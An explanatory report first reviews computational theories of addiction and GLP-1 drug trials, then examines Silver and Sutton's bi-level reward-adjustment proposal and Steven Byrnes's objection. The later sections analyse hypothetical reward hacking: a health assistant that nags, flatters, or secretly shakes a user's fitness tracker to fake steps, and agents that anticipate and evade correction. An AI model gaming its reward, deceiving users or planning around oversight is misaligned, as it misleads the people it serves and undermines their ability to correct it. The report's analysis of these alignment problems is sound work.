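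Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this and found that blocking still occurred. Marks and colleagues (2010) also found evidence against the model. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. If every dose added value, the remaining lever should have become more attractive with use, but the results did not fit this prediction.

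The prediction held up better in a 2014 experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, who suspected that only some animals overvalue drugs. All the rats they tested showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine did not show it with nicotine. Redish takes this as confirmation for the subgroup that matters. The result is encouraging, but the theory now applies to fewer animals than it did in 2004, and to a different drug from the one it was built around. Redish also says that nobody knows whether the rats that overvalue cocaine on other tests lack blocking too.

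Direct stimulation gives much clearer evidence. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) set up a blocking experiment with an ordinary reward and used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, which they would normally have ignored. So an artificial burst of dopamine can drive learning even when the reward is expected, as Redish proposed. It is still unclear whether cocaine does the same, since it raises dopamine more slowly and for longer than a flash of light.

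Redish also predicted that dopamine would rise twice, first at the cue that signals a drug and again when the drug arrives. With a natural reward, the second response fades as the animal learns. Researchers have since recorded both responses in rats taking cocaine, although in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of the dopamine involved in reward. According to *Disordered gambling*, a review of gambling as an addiction, tests in people have given less clear results.

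Later modellers kept the idea of a corrupted learning signal but dropped the part that failed. Dezfouli and colleagues, in *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), added a reward threshold that rises with long use, and their model does produce blocking with cocaine. A human study by Anna Konova and colleagues, reported in Smith's *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System*, gives the model some support. People with cocaine addiction had weaker prediction-error signals than usual, because they responded less to the reward they received, not because they expected something different. However, brain scans of people who are already addicted can't show whether the addiction or the weaker signal came first.

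Dopamine also doesn't explain every addiction. Lüscher and colleagues point out that rats keep taking heroin after researchers have depleted the dopamine in their nucleus accumbens. People on methadone who receive heroin by injection report a marked high without a rise in dopamine in the striatum, the larger region that contains the nucleus accumbens. People can also become addicted to gambling, which involves no drug. There is good evidence that artificial dopamine activity can teach an animal to repeat an action, but the claim that drugs do this in a way learning can never cancel is true, at best, of some drugs in some users.

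### A setpoint that moves

When experimenters make each cocaine infusion larger, rats wait longer before pressing the lever again, and their total intake hardly changes. They seem to keep the amount of drug in their bodies near a particular level, as a thermostat does with temperature. This behavior is hard to explain if their desire for the drug keeps growing.

Keramati and colleagues built their model on this observation. They assume that cocaine raises some internal quantity that the brain regulates, probably the effect of dopamine on certain neurons in the nucleus accumbens. When the quantity is below its setpoint, an infusion is rewarding because it closes part of the gap. But each infusion also raises the setpoint slightly, so repeated use increases the need that the drug relieves. The setpoint falls again during time without the drug, and it always stays within fixed upper and lower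 limits.

The rat data come mainly from experiments that Serge Ahmed and George Koob began publishing in 1998. Rats could press a lever to receive cocaine through a vein. Those with one hour of access a day took a small, stable amount. Those with six hours took more and more over the days, until their intake was three times that of the one-hour group.

A higher setpoint raises intake because the body clears more cocaine per minute when it contains more. Suppose a rat clears a tenth of the drug in its body every few minutes. It must take 1 unit in that time to stay at 10 units, and 3 units to stay at 30.

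Daily access time matters because the setpoint recovers only during the hours without access. Suppose for simplicity that it rises by 7 points for each hour of access and falls by 1 point for each hour without. A one-hour session raises it by 7 points, and the remaining 23 hours are more than enough to undo that. At three hours, the rise and the recovery are both 21 points, so they cancel out. A six-hour session raises it by 42 points, but the other 18 hours lower it by only 18, so it ends each day 24 points higher until it reaches its limit.

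The threshold for escalation in Keramati and colleagues' simulations was also three hours. Experiments with rats had already found that intake does not escalate when sessions are shorter than some minimum length. The model adds a prediction that those results alone do not suggest. Three hours a day should not cause escalation in a new rat, but it should keep intake high in a rat that has already escalated on six hours. Keramati and colleagues proposed this as a test for others to run.

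Recovery is slow. When experimenters cut the six-hour rats back to one hour a day, their intake declined gradually, and it fell faster when the rats had only one hour a week. In the simulation, five weeks of restricted access did not bring the setpoint all the way down.

The moving setpoint can also explain why punishment works less well on heavy users. A dose, like a meal, is more rewarding when the need is greater. With the drive equal to the gap squared, a dose of 3 taken from a level of 0 gives a reward of 100 − 49 = 51 if the setpoint is 10, and 400 − 289 = 111 if it is 20. In one experiment, shocks delivered with the cocaine quickly suppressed lever pressing in both groups of rats. After the shocks stopped, the six-hour rats returned to their old rate within a single 45-minute session, while the one-hour rats were still pressing less after three sessions. In the model, heavy users need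 the drug enough to risk an occasional press, so they discover that the shocks have ended, while many light users never do.

Keramati and colleagues reproduced all these patterns with a single set of parameter values, which makes it less likely that they tuned the model separately to each result. They also tested a new prediction on 21 rats by reducing the dose per infusion from 1 milligram to 0.125 milligrams without warning during a two-hour session. In older models, a rat presses as soon as its level drops below the setpoint, so it should switch directly to a faster steady rate. In the new model, the rat lets its level swing around the setpoint and waits until it is well below before taking a large dose. An unexpectedly small dose leaves the rat still below the setpoint, so it should press in a quick burst before settling into a steady rate. As predicted, the first two gaps between infusions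 were shorter than the later ones.

### Plans or habits

Keramati and colleagues use these patterns to argue that drug seeking is planned. In psychology, a habit is a response that a situation triggers whether or not the animal still wants the result. A planned action depends on predicting the result and judging its worth at that moment. If rats took cocaine out of habit, they would keep pressing after they had passed the setpoint, because pressing had been rewarding until then. Once they had learned that more cocaine was unpleasant, they would stop, and they would not start again until long after the level had dropped too low. Their intake would swing between binges and long gaps. Instead it stays regular, even after escalation. Outside the laboratory, people who need money and a dealer before they can take a drug also have to plan.

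Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* presents good evidence on the other side. In one experiment, people learned responses that led to rewards, and researchers then made some of the rewards worthless. People with cocaine addiction kept responding for the worthless rewards significantly more often than a comparison group did, although the two groups responded equally for rewards that still had value. In rats that have sought cocaine for several weeks, blocking dopamine in a brain area associated with habits reduces the seeking, but blocking it in a neighbouring area associated with planning does not.

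Lüscher and colleagues suggest that some of these findings can be reconciled by separating drug taking from drug seeking. Every lever press in the escalation experiments could deliver cocaine within seconds, so those experiments are about taking. A rat that works for a long time at one lever to gain access to another is seeking, and it has no fresh drug in its blood to regulate. The steady pacing is good evidence that rats regulate what they take, but much weaker evidence about how they seek it. People probably seek drugs through both habit and planning, since a person can follow an old route to a dealer out of habit and still work out a new one when the police have closed the street.

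A more basic weakness is that, in the model, a rat that has never had cocaine must already be below the setpoint, or its first dose would earn no reward. Most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine if the dose is high enough, so most of them must start with a deficit. Keramati and colleagues admit that nobody has an objective measure of this deficit apart from drug taking itself, which makes the explanation circular in the same way as the financial setpoint. They suggest that life in a bare cage leaves rats short of stimulation. If so, better living conditions should reduce drug use, which researchers can at least test without measuring a setpoint.

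### Most users, and what they prefer

The evidence for that prediction goes back to Rat Park, an experiment that Bruce Alexander and colleagues published around 1980. When offered morphine, rats housed together in a large, varied enclosure drank much less than rats living alone in standard cages. Many later studies, in which researchers gave rats new objects, other rewards or company, also support the prediction.

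Even in ordinary cages, most rats do not become addicted in the clinical sense. Psychiatrists now judge addiction less by how much someone takes than by compulsion, which means continuing despite serious harm. In one widely used test, researchers count a rat as showing addiction-like behaviour only if it keeps pressing when a signal shows that no cocaine is available, works unusually hard for each dose, and continues when the dose comes with a shock. Lüscher and colleagues report that only about 20 percent of rats meet this standard after a long history of cocaine use, which they consider close to the human proportion.

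Lüscher and colleagues conclude that escalation doesn't predict which animals will become compulsive, and that animals can become compulsive without escalating first. A moving setpoint may therefore explain why heavy users need more, but it may not explain well why a few of them cannot stop. Half of the mice that stimulate their dopamine neurons with light persist despite shocks, compared with a fifth of the rats that take cocaine. The species and methods differ, but the comparison suggests that the more directly something drives the learning signal, the fewer animals can resist it.

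Rats' choices also count against the idea that drugs overwhelm everything else. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir, Ahmed and colleagues let rats choose between a lever that delivered cocaine and one that delivered water sweetened with saccharin, and the rats reliably chose the saccharin. Neither option met a nutritional need, so if saccharin attracts rats because they overestimate its nutritional value, that error influenced their choices more than one of the most addictive drugs known.

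This result seems to conflict with an older finding that rats work longer for cocaine than for saccharin when each successive reward takes more presses. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* proposes that this happens because cocaine is a stimulant and makes rats press more. The researchers repeated the effort test on 23 further rats with a ten-minute pause after each reward, long enough for the stimulation to wear off. With the pause, rats worked far less for cocaine, and about as hard for it as for sweetened water. That removes much of the conflict but not all of it, since rats that valued the two equally should not strongly prefer one when choosing between them. Redish thinks the two tests engage different decision systems in the brain, which value cocaine differently.

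Social contact also competes with drugs. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (Manu, 2025) describes experiments, including 2018 work by Marco Venniro and colleagues, in which rats consistently chose time with another rat over heroin or methamphetamine, even after long drug use. The protection is probably not permanent. In *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction*, mice learned to prefer a place where they had received cocaine. Four 15-minute sessions with another mouse in a different place removed this preference and kept it from returning when the mice next received cocaine, but it returned after four more cocaine sessions.

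A minority of rats do choose the drug. Redish reports that the rats that pick cocaine over saccharin are the same ones that will cross an electrified floor to get it. Lüscher and colleagues describe a similar result for alcohol, where the rats that initially preferred it to saccharin later drank it despite shocks or a bitter additive. Averages over all users therefore hide the group that a theory of addiction most needs to explain.

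Manu uses evidence of this kind to argue that addiction is an understandable response to distress by people with few alternatives, not a compulsion. Many people stop using drugs without treatment, which would be impossible if they had lost all control. This is a fair objection to the view that addicts are helpless, but a weaker one to Lüscher and colleagues, who define compulsion as persisting despite harm. A person can do that for years and then stop. Neither account yet explains why two people, or two rats in identical cages, so often end up differently.

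### Appetite drugs and alcohol

If the brain computes reward partly from signals about the body's needs, then changing those signals might reduce the desire for an addictive drug. The intestine releases a hormone called GLP-1, which also occurs in brain areas involved in reward. Medicines that imitate GLP-1, such as semaglutide, reduce appetite, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Some patients taking them noticed that they also lost interest in alcohol.

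*GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* describes the first randomised trial for alcohol addiction, in which 127 patients received weekly injections of either exenatide, an older drug of this type, or a placebo. Exenatide did not significantly reduce the number of heavy drinking days, but it weakened the response of reward-related brain areas to pictures of alcohol and other cues. It also seemed to reduce drinking among the 30 patients with obesity, though this result came from a secondary analysis.

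Hendershot and colleagues gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 people who had an alcohol problem but were not seeking treatment. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), they report that semaglutide reduced craving and the number of drinks people had on the days they drank, but did not change how many days they drank.

The strongest result so far comes from a trial that followed up the hint about obesity. In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) enrolled 108 people with obesity who wanted help with their drinking. All were offered cognitive behavioural therapy, and half received semaglutide at the full weight-loss dose. After 26 weeks, the share of heavy drinking days had fallen by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. After adjusting for differences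 at the start, the researchers estimated the drug's effect at 13.7 points. According to NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026), doctors would need to treat about four people for one to benefit, compared with seven or more for the approved medicines.

Klausen and colleagues blindfolded participants and played them music through headphones, in case the click of the semaglutide pen revealed which injection they were getting. Some participants may still have guessed from nausea or rapid weight loss. But blood markers of alcohol supported what participants said about their drinking, so biased reporting is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

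*When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) compares these trials with a 2026 trial of semaglutide tablets. The tablets reduced heavy drinking days and everyday craving, but the trial missed its main target, which was craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory. Singh and Das conclude that the drugs make people drink less heavily, but that nobody has shown that they produce lasting abstinence or that the benefit continues after treatment ends. They also list explanations that have little to do with addiction, such as that people who feel sick or full may drink less of anything.

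Alcohol is a poor test of the theory for a related reason. It is high in calories, so a drug that reduces the desire for calories might reduce drinking without affecting whatever is specific to addiction. Cigarettes have no calories, and among the smokers in Hendershot and colleagues' trial, those on semaglutide cut down more than those on placebo, but they were a small part of a small trial. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* lists several trials with other addictive drugs that were under way when it was published. A clear benefit in treating addiction to a drug without calories would be much better evidence that the signals governing hunger also govern addiction.

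## The case for grounded rewards adjusted by human feedback

Silver and Sutton want agents to pursue rewards measured in the world while people's reactions to the results keep adjusting what earns reward. Their proposal relies on people being able to change a machine's reward function whenever they like. An animal, by contrast, cannot rewrite the rules by which its brain computes reward. If a sweetener or a drug triggers reward misleadingly, learning can repair some of the damage, but only evolution can change the rules. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and Sutton shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for early reinforcement learning algorithms.

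### Why human ratings hold an agent back

An expert who rates the health assistant's advice in advance is guessing how that advice will affect the user. In most reinforcement learning, the agent estimates such effects with its own value function. Silver and Sutton point out that training on human ratings let developers do without a value function, because the expert's opinion took its place. The agent then learns the expert's opinion, including any mistakes, and isn't corrected by what actually happens to the user.

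Go provides a famous example of such a mistake. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators suspected that its 37th move was an error, but AlphaGo won and players came to admire the move. Experts rating each move before seeing how the game turned out might well have trained the program not to play this one. A later program, AlphaZero, learned chess and Go entirely by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play both games.

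DeepMind's AlphaProof did something similar in mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In all these cases an exact rule decides whether the agent has succeeded. Heart rate indicates someone's health much less reliably than the final position in a game of Go indicates who won. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended problems. Their examples show that agents can surpass human judgement when the reward is right, but not how well they would do when it is only roughly right.

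Human rating imposes a lower ceiling on some tasks than on others. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by having a person choose the better of two short clips about 900 times. A reward function for a backflip is hard to write, but people can recognize a good backflip, and the rater could watch the robot land. Someone rating a diet plan can't watch its effects, so the ceiling should be lowest where consequences take longest to appear.

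An agent that imitates people also learns their errors. Silver and Sutton write that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond both ways of thinking by testing them against the world. Silver used a similar example in an interview for WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. He said a language model released among people who thought the world was flat would keep repeating this error, however much it improved its own code, if it could not interact with the world.

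This is a fair point about a model that only imitates text, but it applies less well to current language models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, as WIRED notes. When a model can run a test, the result can show that its training data was wrong.

### Turning a goal into a reward

Silver and Sutton think many signals could supply the reward in place of human ratings, and they list about two dozen, including cost, hunger, crop yields, exam results, profit, pain, "likes" and energy consumption. People can still be a large part of the experience the agent learns from. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that this experience includes dealing with humans.

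A developer could pick one of these signals and build an agent to maximise it. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argued that even a simple reward could produce broad intelligence in a complex enough environment. For example, a squirrel that maximises its food supply must recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, climb and cope with other squirrels. But an agent that pursues one fixed signal is not much use as an assistant, because the same user may want to get fitter this month and learn Spanish the next.

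Silver and Sutton therefore suggest making the reward function itself a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number, the reward. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the network selects the measurements that determine the reward. It might combine her heart rate, sleep and steps if she types "improve my fitness", or return her exam mark if she types "help me learn Spanish".

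The network's initial choice may be poor, so the user also reports how satisfied she is, and these reports adjust the weights. This two-level reward adjustment is at the centre of the debate. Silver and Sutton call it bi-level optimisation because one process of improvement runs inside another. The health assistant might receive only one satisfaction rating a week, while its sensors measure the user day and night.

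### One maximisation inside another

Silver and Sutton describe the scheme only in words, but it is easy to write down. Let w stand for the weights of the reward function and R(w) for the reward it gives on a particular day. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the current weights:

π(w) = the policy π that maximises the average of R₁(w) + γR₂(w) + γ²R₃(w) + …

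This is the discounted sum from the beginning of the report, except that the reward now depends on w. The average is over everything that might happen when the agent follows the policy. At the upper level, the system looks for the weights that lead to the most satisfied user:

w* = the weights w that maximise the average satisfaction when the agent follows π(w)

The upper level never tells the agent what to do. It can change the agent's behaviour only by changing what the agent finds rewarding.

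Suppose the health assistant can choose between two policies, coaching the user honestly or nagging her at night to get up and walk. Its reward is a weighted sum of her daily steps, in thousands, and her hours of sleep. She also rates her satisfaction out of 10, but this rating is not part of the reward.

| Policy | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Satisfaction | Reward, sleep weight 0.5 | Reward, sleep weight 2.5 |
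|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 8 | 7 | 8 | 11.5 | 25.5 |
| Night-time nagging | 12 | 5 | 4 | 14.5 | 24.5 |

The weight on steps is 1 throughout. With a sleep weight of 0.5, nagging scores 14.5 and coaching 11.5, and the user rates her satisfaction with nagging at 4. After her feedback raises the sleep weight to 2.5, coaching scores 25.5 and nagging 24.5, and her satisfaction rises to 8. Nobody had to tell the assistant that nagging was bad or predict that it would nag.

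The user only reports a 4, and the system has to work out which weight to change and in which direction. Coaching earns a higher reward than nagging only when the sleep weight is above 2. If the assistant always picks the policy with the higher reward, it still nags after the weight rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The user then reports another 4, and the upper level gets no evidence that raising the weight was the right direction.

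Algorithms can get around this by having the agent choose probabilistically. For example, it could coach with probability 1 / (1 + eᵐ), where m is the number of points by which nagging outscores coaching and e is about 2.718. Small changes in the weight then change her average satisfaction.

| Sleep weight | Nagging's lead | Chance of coaching | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5% | 4.2 |
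| 1 | 2 | 12% | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 27% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 2.5 | −1 | 73% | 6.9 |

Ratings now improve as the agent nags less, but the system can discover this only if the agent keeps nagging some of the time. The ratings must also be accurate enough to reveal a difference between 4.2 and 4.5. If the user rated the assistant once a week and her mood varied, detecting that difference would take many weeks.

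Adjustment can also raise the sleep weight too far. Another possible policy, telling her to stay in bed, gives 4 thousand steps, 8 hours of sleep and a satisfaction of 5. This policy earns the most once the sleep weight rises above 4. At a weight of 5, it gets 44 points and coaching gets 43. Her next ratings would then lower the weight again. Any weight between 2 and 4 produces the same good coaching, so her ratings can't narrow that range until a new situation arises in which weights within it lead to different behavior.

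The formulas assume that the agent finishes learning before the weights change. In a real assistant, the weights would change while the agent was still learning, so its reward would change too.

### What the whole system maximises

In a footnote to the essay, Silver and Sutton write that one may also treat the human feedback as the single reward for the whole system. The reward computed from steps and sleep then becomes an intrinsic reward, one that the system constructs for itself because pursuing it helps with the overall objective.

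On this reading, steps and sleep are useful as rewards because satisfaction ratings are rare and late, while the tracker provides measurements all the time. The body similarly uses taste as a quick estimate, then revises it with signals from the gut and blood. Steps and sleep correspond to taste, and the user's rating corresponds to rehydration. But unlike water reaching the blood, which is what the thirsty animal needs, a satisfaction rating is another proxy for what the user wants.

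The two readings describe the same calculation but highlight different risks. Suppose the assistant could also praise the user whatever she did, which led to 5 thousand steps, 6 hours of sleep and a satisfaction of 9. If the reward is a positively weighted sum of only steps and sleep, coaching earns more than flattery because it produces more of both. But Silver and Sutton's network also takes the conversation as input, so it could learn to reward compliments, and her ratings would push it that way. A simple reward function protects the user from this, though it would also be slower to pick up things she cares about that no sensor measures.

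### Algorithms that learn a reward function

Silver and Sutton's essay contains no experiment testing the scheme. It cites *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* by Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) for the idea of an intrinsic reward. In that paper, a simulated agent explores a playroom and receives a bonus when lights or sounds change in ways it did not predict. The bonus helped it learn a long sequence of actions that made a toy monkey cry out. The researchers wrote the rule for the bonus by hand, though later researchers had algorithms find the reward function.

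Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested many reward functions. They let simulated agents learn from each one over a lifetime, then scored the agents with a separate measure of fitness that the agents never saw. In one world, food lay in one corner of a grid and water in another, and an agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Fitness counted only the time an agent spent not hungry. Yet the best reward functions also penalized thirst, because agents then learned sooner to drink before eating.

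The best reward for an agent to learn from can differ from the goal its designers care about, which is the main reason to have two levels. But the method discards an enormous number of simulated lives. Because each user of the health assistant has only one life, designers can't test rewards on users in the same way.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* by Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) avoids most of that waste. The agent plays a video game and improves its policy using the game score plus a learned bonus. The algorithm then works out how a slightly different bonus would have changed that improvement and thereby the score, and it adjusts the bonus to raise the score. The agent can therefore learn both its policy and the bonus in a single run. Agents with the learned bonus did better than agents with the score alone in most, but not all, of the Atari games and simulated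 robot tasks tested.

In a 2019 paper on a capture-the-flag video game, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues came closest to the reward network that Silver and Sutton describe. Wins came too rarely and too late to teach an agent much by themselves, so each agent gave its own weights to events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and learned to maximise the weighted total. At the upper level, where only winning counted, a population of agents competed, and those that won less often copied the winners with small changes to the weights. The trained agents won more often than strong human players.

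It is harder for an upper level to correct for a bad reward. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*. They combined the true reward for a task with extra rewards based on a designer's hunches, some helpful and some misleading. Their algorithm learned how much of each to use, and the agents still performed well when the hunches were wrong. An upper level could similarly learn that the health assistant should give less weight to steps.

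Language models can now write the reward function as well. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions as code, trained simulated robots on them, and gave GPT-4 the results so that it could write better ones. GPT-4's reward functions outperformed those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks. The system could also take comments from a person who had watched the robot move, which makes it more like an assistant whose user gives feedback in plain English.

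Together these results make a good case that two-level learning works as an algorithm. In most of them, though, the upper level was a score that a simulator computed exactly, without the politeness that can inflate human ratings. The 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues did use human judgements, and one of its results favours continuous adjustment. When the researchers collected all the judgements in advance and then kept the reward function fixed, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies went on indefinitely. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns.

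### The safety argument

Silver and Sutton accept that their agents would increase some risks. An agent that acts by itself for months gives people fewer chances to step in, so they think it needs "a high bar of trust and responsibility". One that reasons in ways not learned from humans may be harder to understand. They also expect some people to lose their jobs, and they call for more research on how to make the transition safely. But they argue that learning from experience also has safety benefits that people tend to overlook.

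An agent that keeps learning can notice when a pandemic or a hardware fault has changed its surroundings and adapt, while a fixed system goes on doing what it learned before. The agent might also recognise that its behaviour is causing concern or distress, and behave differently.

However, an agent that recognises distress won't necessarily act on it. At a sleep weight of 0.5, the health assistant might detect that the user is exhausted and angry, but it would still get more reward from nagging her. It would have a reason to stop only if she were likely to switch it off, or if her anger changed the reward function. The benefit of recognising distress therefore depends heavily on whether the upper level adjusts the reward function in response to her feedback.

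Correcting the reward function is therefore the most important part of the argument. Silver and Sutton illustrate it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that maximises paperclip production. With a fixed reward, the AI might use up all the Earth's resources, but if the reward were adjustable, signs of human concern would change it long before then. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when they find that someone is gaming the system or neglecting long-term well-being. For example, a sales manager who finds that bonuses for new contracts have led staff to sign up customers who can't pay will change the bonus.

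The Gran Turismo engineers worked this way when they added a reward for passing. Two-level adjustment would make such repairs routine and let users make them too, which is an advantage over choosing a reward function only once. But Silver and Sutton say only that trial and error can "often" correct a misaligned reward, and Byrnes objects that it won't work on an agent that can anticipate the correction.

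Finally, Silver and Sutton argue that physical experience takes time. An AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but the trials would still take years. Where progress depends on physical experience, these delays may naturally limit how quickly AI systems can improve themselves.

Waiting for physical results slows only the agents that need them to learn. An agent that learns from proofs, software or a simulator can gain experience as fast as its computers run. Slow results also delay human correction. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, the people who would adjust the agent's reward learn about them no sooner than the agent does.

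### From the essay to a company

Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue this kind of learning at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest seed round in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in the company, describes its aim as learning systems that go beyond the limits of human knowledge.

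The company plans to rely less on human data than the essay proposed. Silver and Sutton described agents that would learn from vast amounts of experience in addition to what they learned from human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the venture capital firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, starting with basic motor skills, with no pre-training or imitation of people.

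Silver told WIRED that the agents would live in simulations, where they could learn to achieve goals and work together, but he was reluctant to describe them further. He also presented simulation as a safety measure, because researchers could watch how an agent treats others, including agents less intelligent than itself. Ravi Mhatre, whose firm Lightspeed Ventures has invested in the company, said the approach may be a better way to build aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour.

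Watching agents in a simulation before release is sensible and puts no one at risk. But an agent could treat weaker agents well there because cooperation increases its reward, and then treat people differently where it doesn't. The platform-game agent also seemed to have learned the right goal until the researchers moved the coin and the agent ran past it. An agent that never imitates people won't pick up their habit of lying, as Mhatre argues, but it also won't pick up their sense of what counts as harm, so its reward function would have to convey much more.

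Training in simulation also undermines two of the essay's arguments for safety. Simulated experience can run much faster than the physical world, so the natural brake that real-world delays put on progress would be weaker. A simulated user's satisfaction is only as informative as the simulation, so feedback from real people would have to come later or in some other way.

Outsiders can't yet tell how Ineffable Intelligence will handle this. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, written after the company's computing cluster came online in June 2026, found that the company had published no paper, demonstration or benchmark. FutureSearch's median forecast for a first public result was February 2028.

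The company has hired people who know how to build the upper level. Six researchers and executives joined as "cofounders" in September 2026, Kahn reports. They include Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on the capture-the-flag agents, and Junhyuk Oh, a co-author of the 2018 paper on learned bonuses, who will run reinforcement learning. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh and colleagues let a system learn the rule that agents use to update themselves, and the learned rule beat the best hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. These hires don't show what the company's agents will receive rewards for.

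Sutton, by contrast, has founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. They argue that an agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate and that it has to keep learning after its release, as Sutton also argued in a lecture at MIT (The Tech, 2026). If they are right, good behaviour in Silver's simulations is limited evidence of how an agent will behave outside them, and no test before release can establish how an agent will behave once it has learned more.

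Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's design for such an agent. Every component learns continually, and the agent keeps creating new concepts to plan with. It also sets itself subtasks based on those concepts, so it would choose many of its own day-to-day goals even if people had chosen the main reward.

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the choice of main reward is arbitrary. For a chess program the reward is winning, for a squirrel it might be nuts, and a general agent should perhaps also be rewarded for understanding its environment better. Sutton also said that digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably succeed people as they are now. He compared preparing for this to raising children, in whom parents can try to instil good values without dictating their goals. This is a looser aim than that of the 2025 essay, in which users could keep adjusting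 an agent's reward function for as long as the agent worked for them.

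## The case that adjusting the reward function will not align the agent

Silver and Sutton trust people to correct a reward function that turns out badly. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes replies that correction won't solve the problem, because every reward function it could produce would also be bad. He agrees with much of their essay, and he too expects powerful AI to come from agents that learn by reinforcement. He works full time on how to align such agents, and says that neither he nor anyone else has a plan that would work.

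### The argument in steps

Byrnes doesn't number his premises, but the argument has four:

1. Any reward function built from measurements such as steps, profit or user ratings gives more reward for some harmful or deceptive plan than for what people intended.
2. Feedback that only chooses among such reward functions therefore only chooses which bad plan earns the most.
3. Developers can find and fix bad behaviour only until the agent is able to foresee the fix and plan around it.
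4. An agent trained this way has no concern for people that would stop it from carrying out a harmful plan.

He concludes that such an agent, once capable enough, will act against people whenever that pays, however often they have adjusted its reward function.

The argument depends on every premise. If some reward functions were safe, feedback might lead to one. If developers could always repair the agent, a bad reward function would do only temporary damage. And an agent that cared about its user might reject a harmful plan even though the plan would increase its reward.

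### A tracker on a paint shaker

Suppose the health assistant, which so far has only sent messages, now also controls a household robot and can use the paint shaker that Byrnes imagines. While the user works at her desk, the robot straps her tracker to the shaker, then returns the tracker before she notices it is missing. The tracker records 30,000 steps. She sleeps 7 hours, and because she likes her figures and doesn't know about the shaker, she rates her satisfaction at 8.

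| Policy | Steps recorded (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Satisfaction | Reward, sleep weight 0.5 | Reward, sleep weight 2.5 | Reward, sleep weight 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 8 | 7 | 8 | 11.5 | 25.5 | 218 |
| Night-time nagging | 12 | 5 | 4 | 14.5 | 24.5 | 162 |
| Staying in bed | 4 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 24 | 244 |
| Shaking the tracker | 30 | 7 | 8 | 33.5 | 47.5 | 240 |

Raising the sleep weight to 2.5 was enough to make coaching the best policy when there was no shaker, but with the shaker, no pair of weights puts coaching first. Coaching earns 8a + 7b and shaking earns 30a + 7b, where a is the weight on steps and b is the weight on sleep. If a is positive, shaking leads by 22a. If a is 0 and b is positive, the two tie and staying in bed beats both. Negative weights don't help either. The problem doesn't show up in her ratings, because she is as satisfied with shaking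 as with coaching.

Byrnes pictures two-level adjustment as a user pressing "good" and "bad" buttons to tune perhaps 100 weights in the reward function, though he says the description is vague and he may have misread it. If every setting of the weights leads to dangerous behaviour, he writes, the user is choosing her place in a "100-dimensional snake pit".

Adding a measurement can stop one kind of gaming but leave others open. Suppose the user's phone also records how far she travels on foot, which is 5 kilometres with coaching and none with shaking. Coaching then earns more reward than shaking if the weight on each kilometre is more than 4.4 times the weight on a thousand steps. But the robot could still avoid coaching her by tying the phone and the tracker to a neighbour's dog. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models,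 where developers patch one kind of gaming and the model starts gaming something they weren't monitoring.

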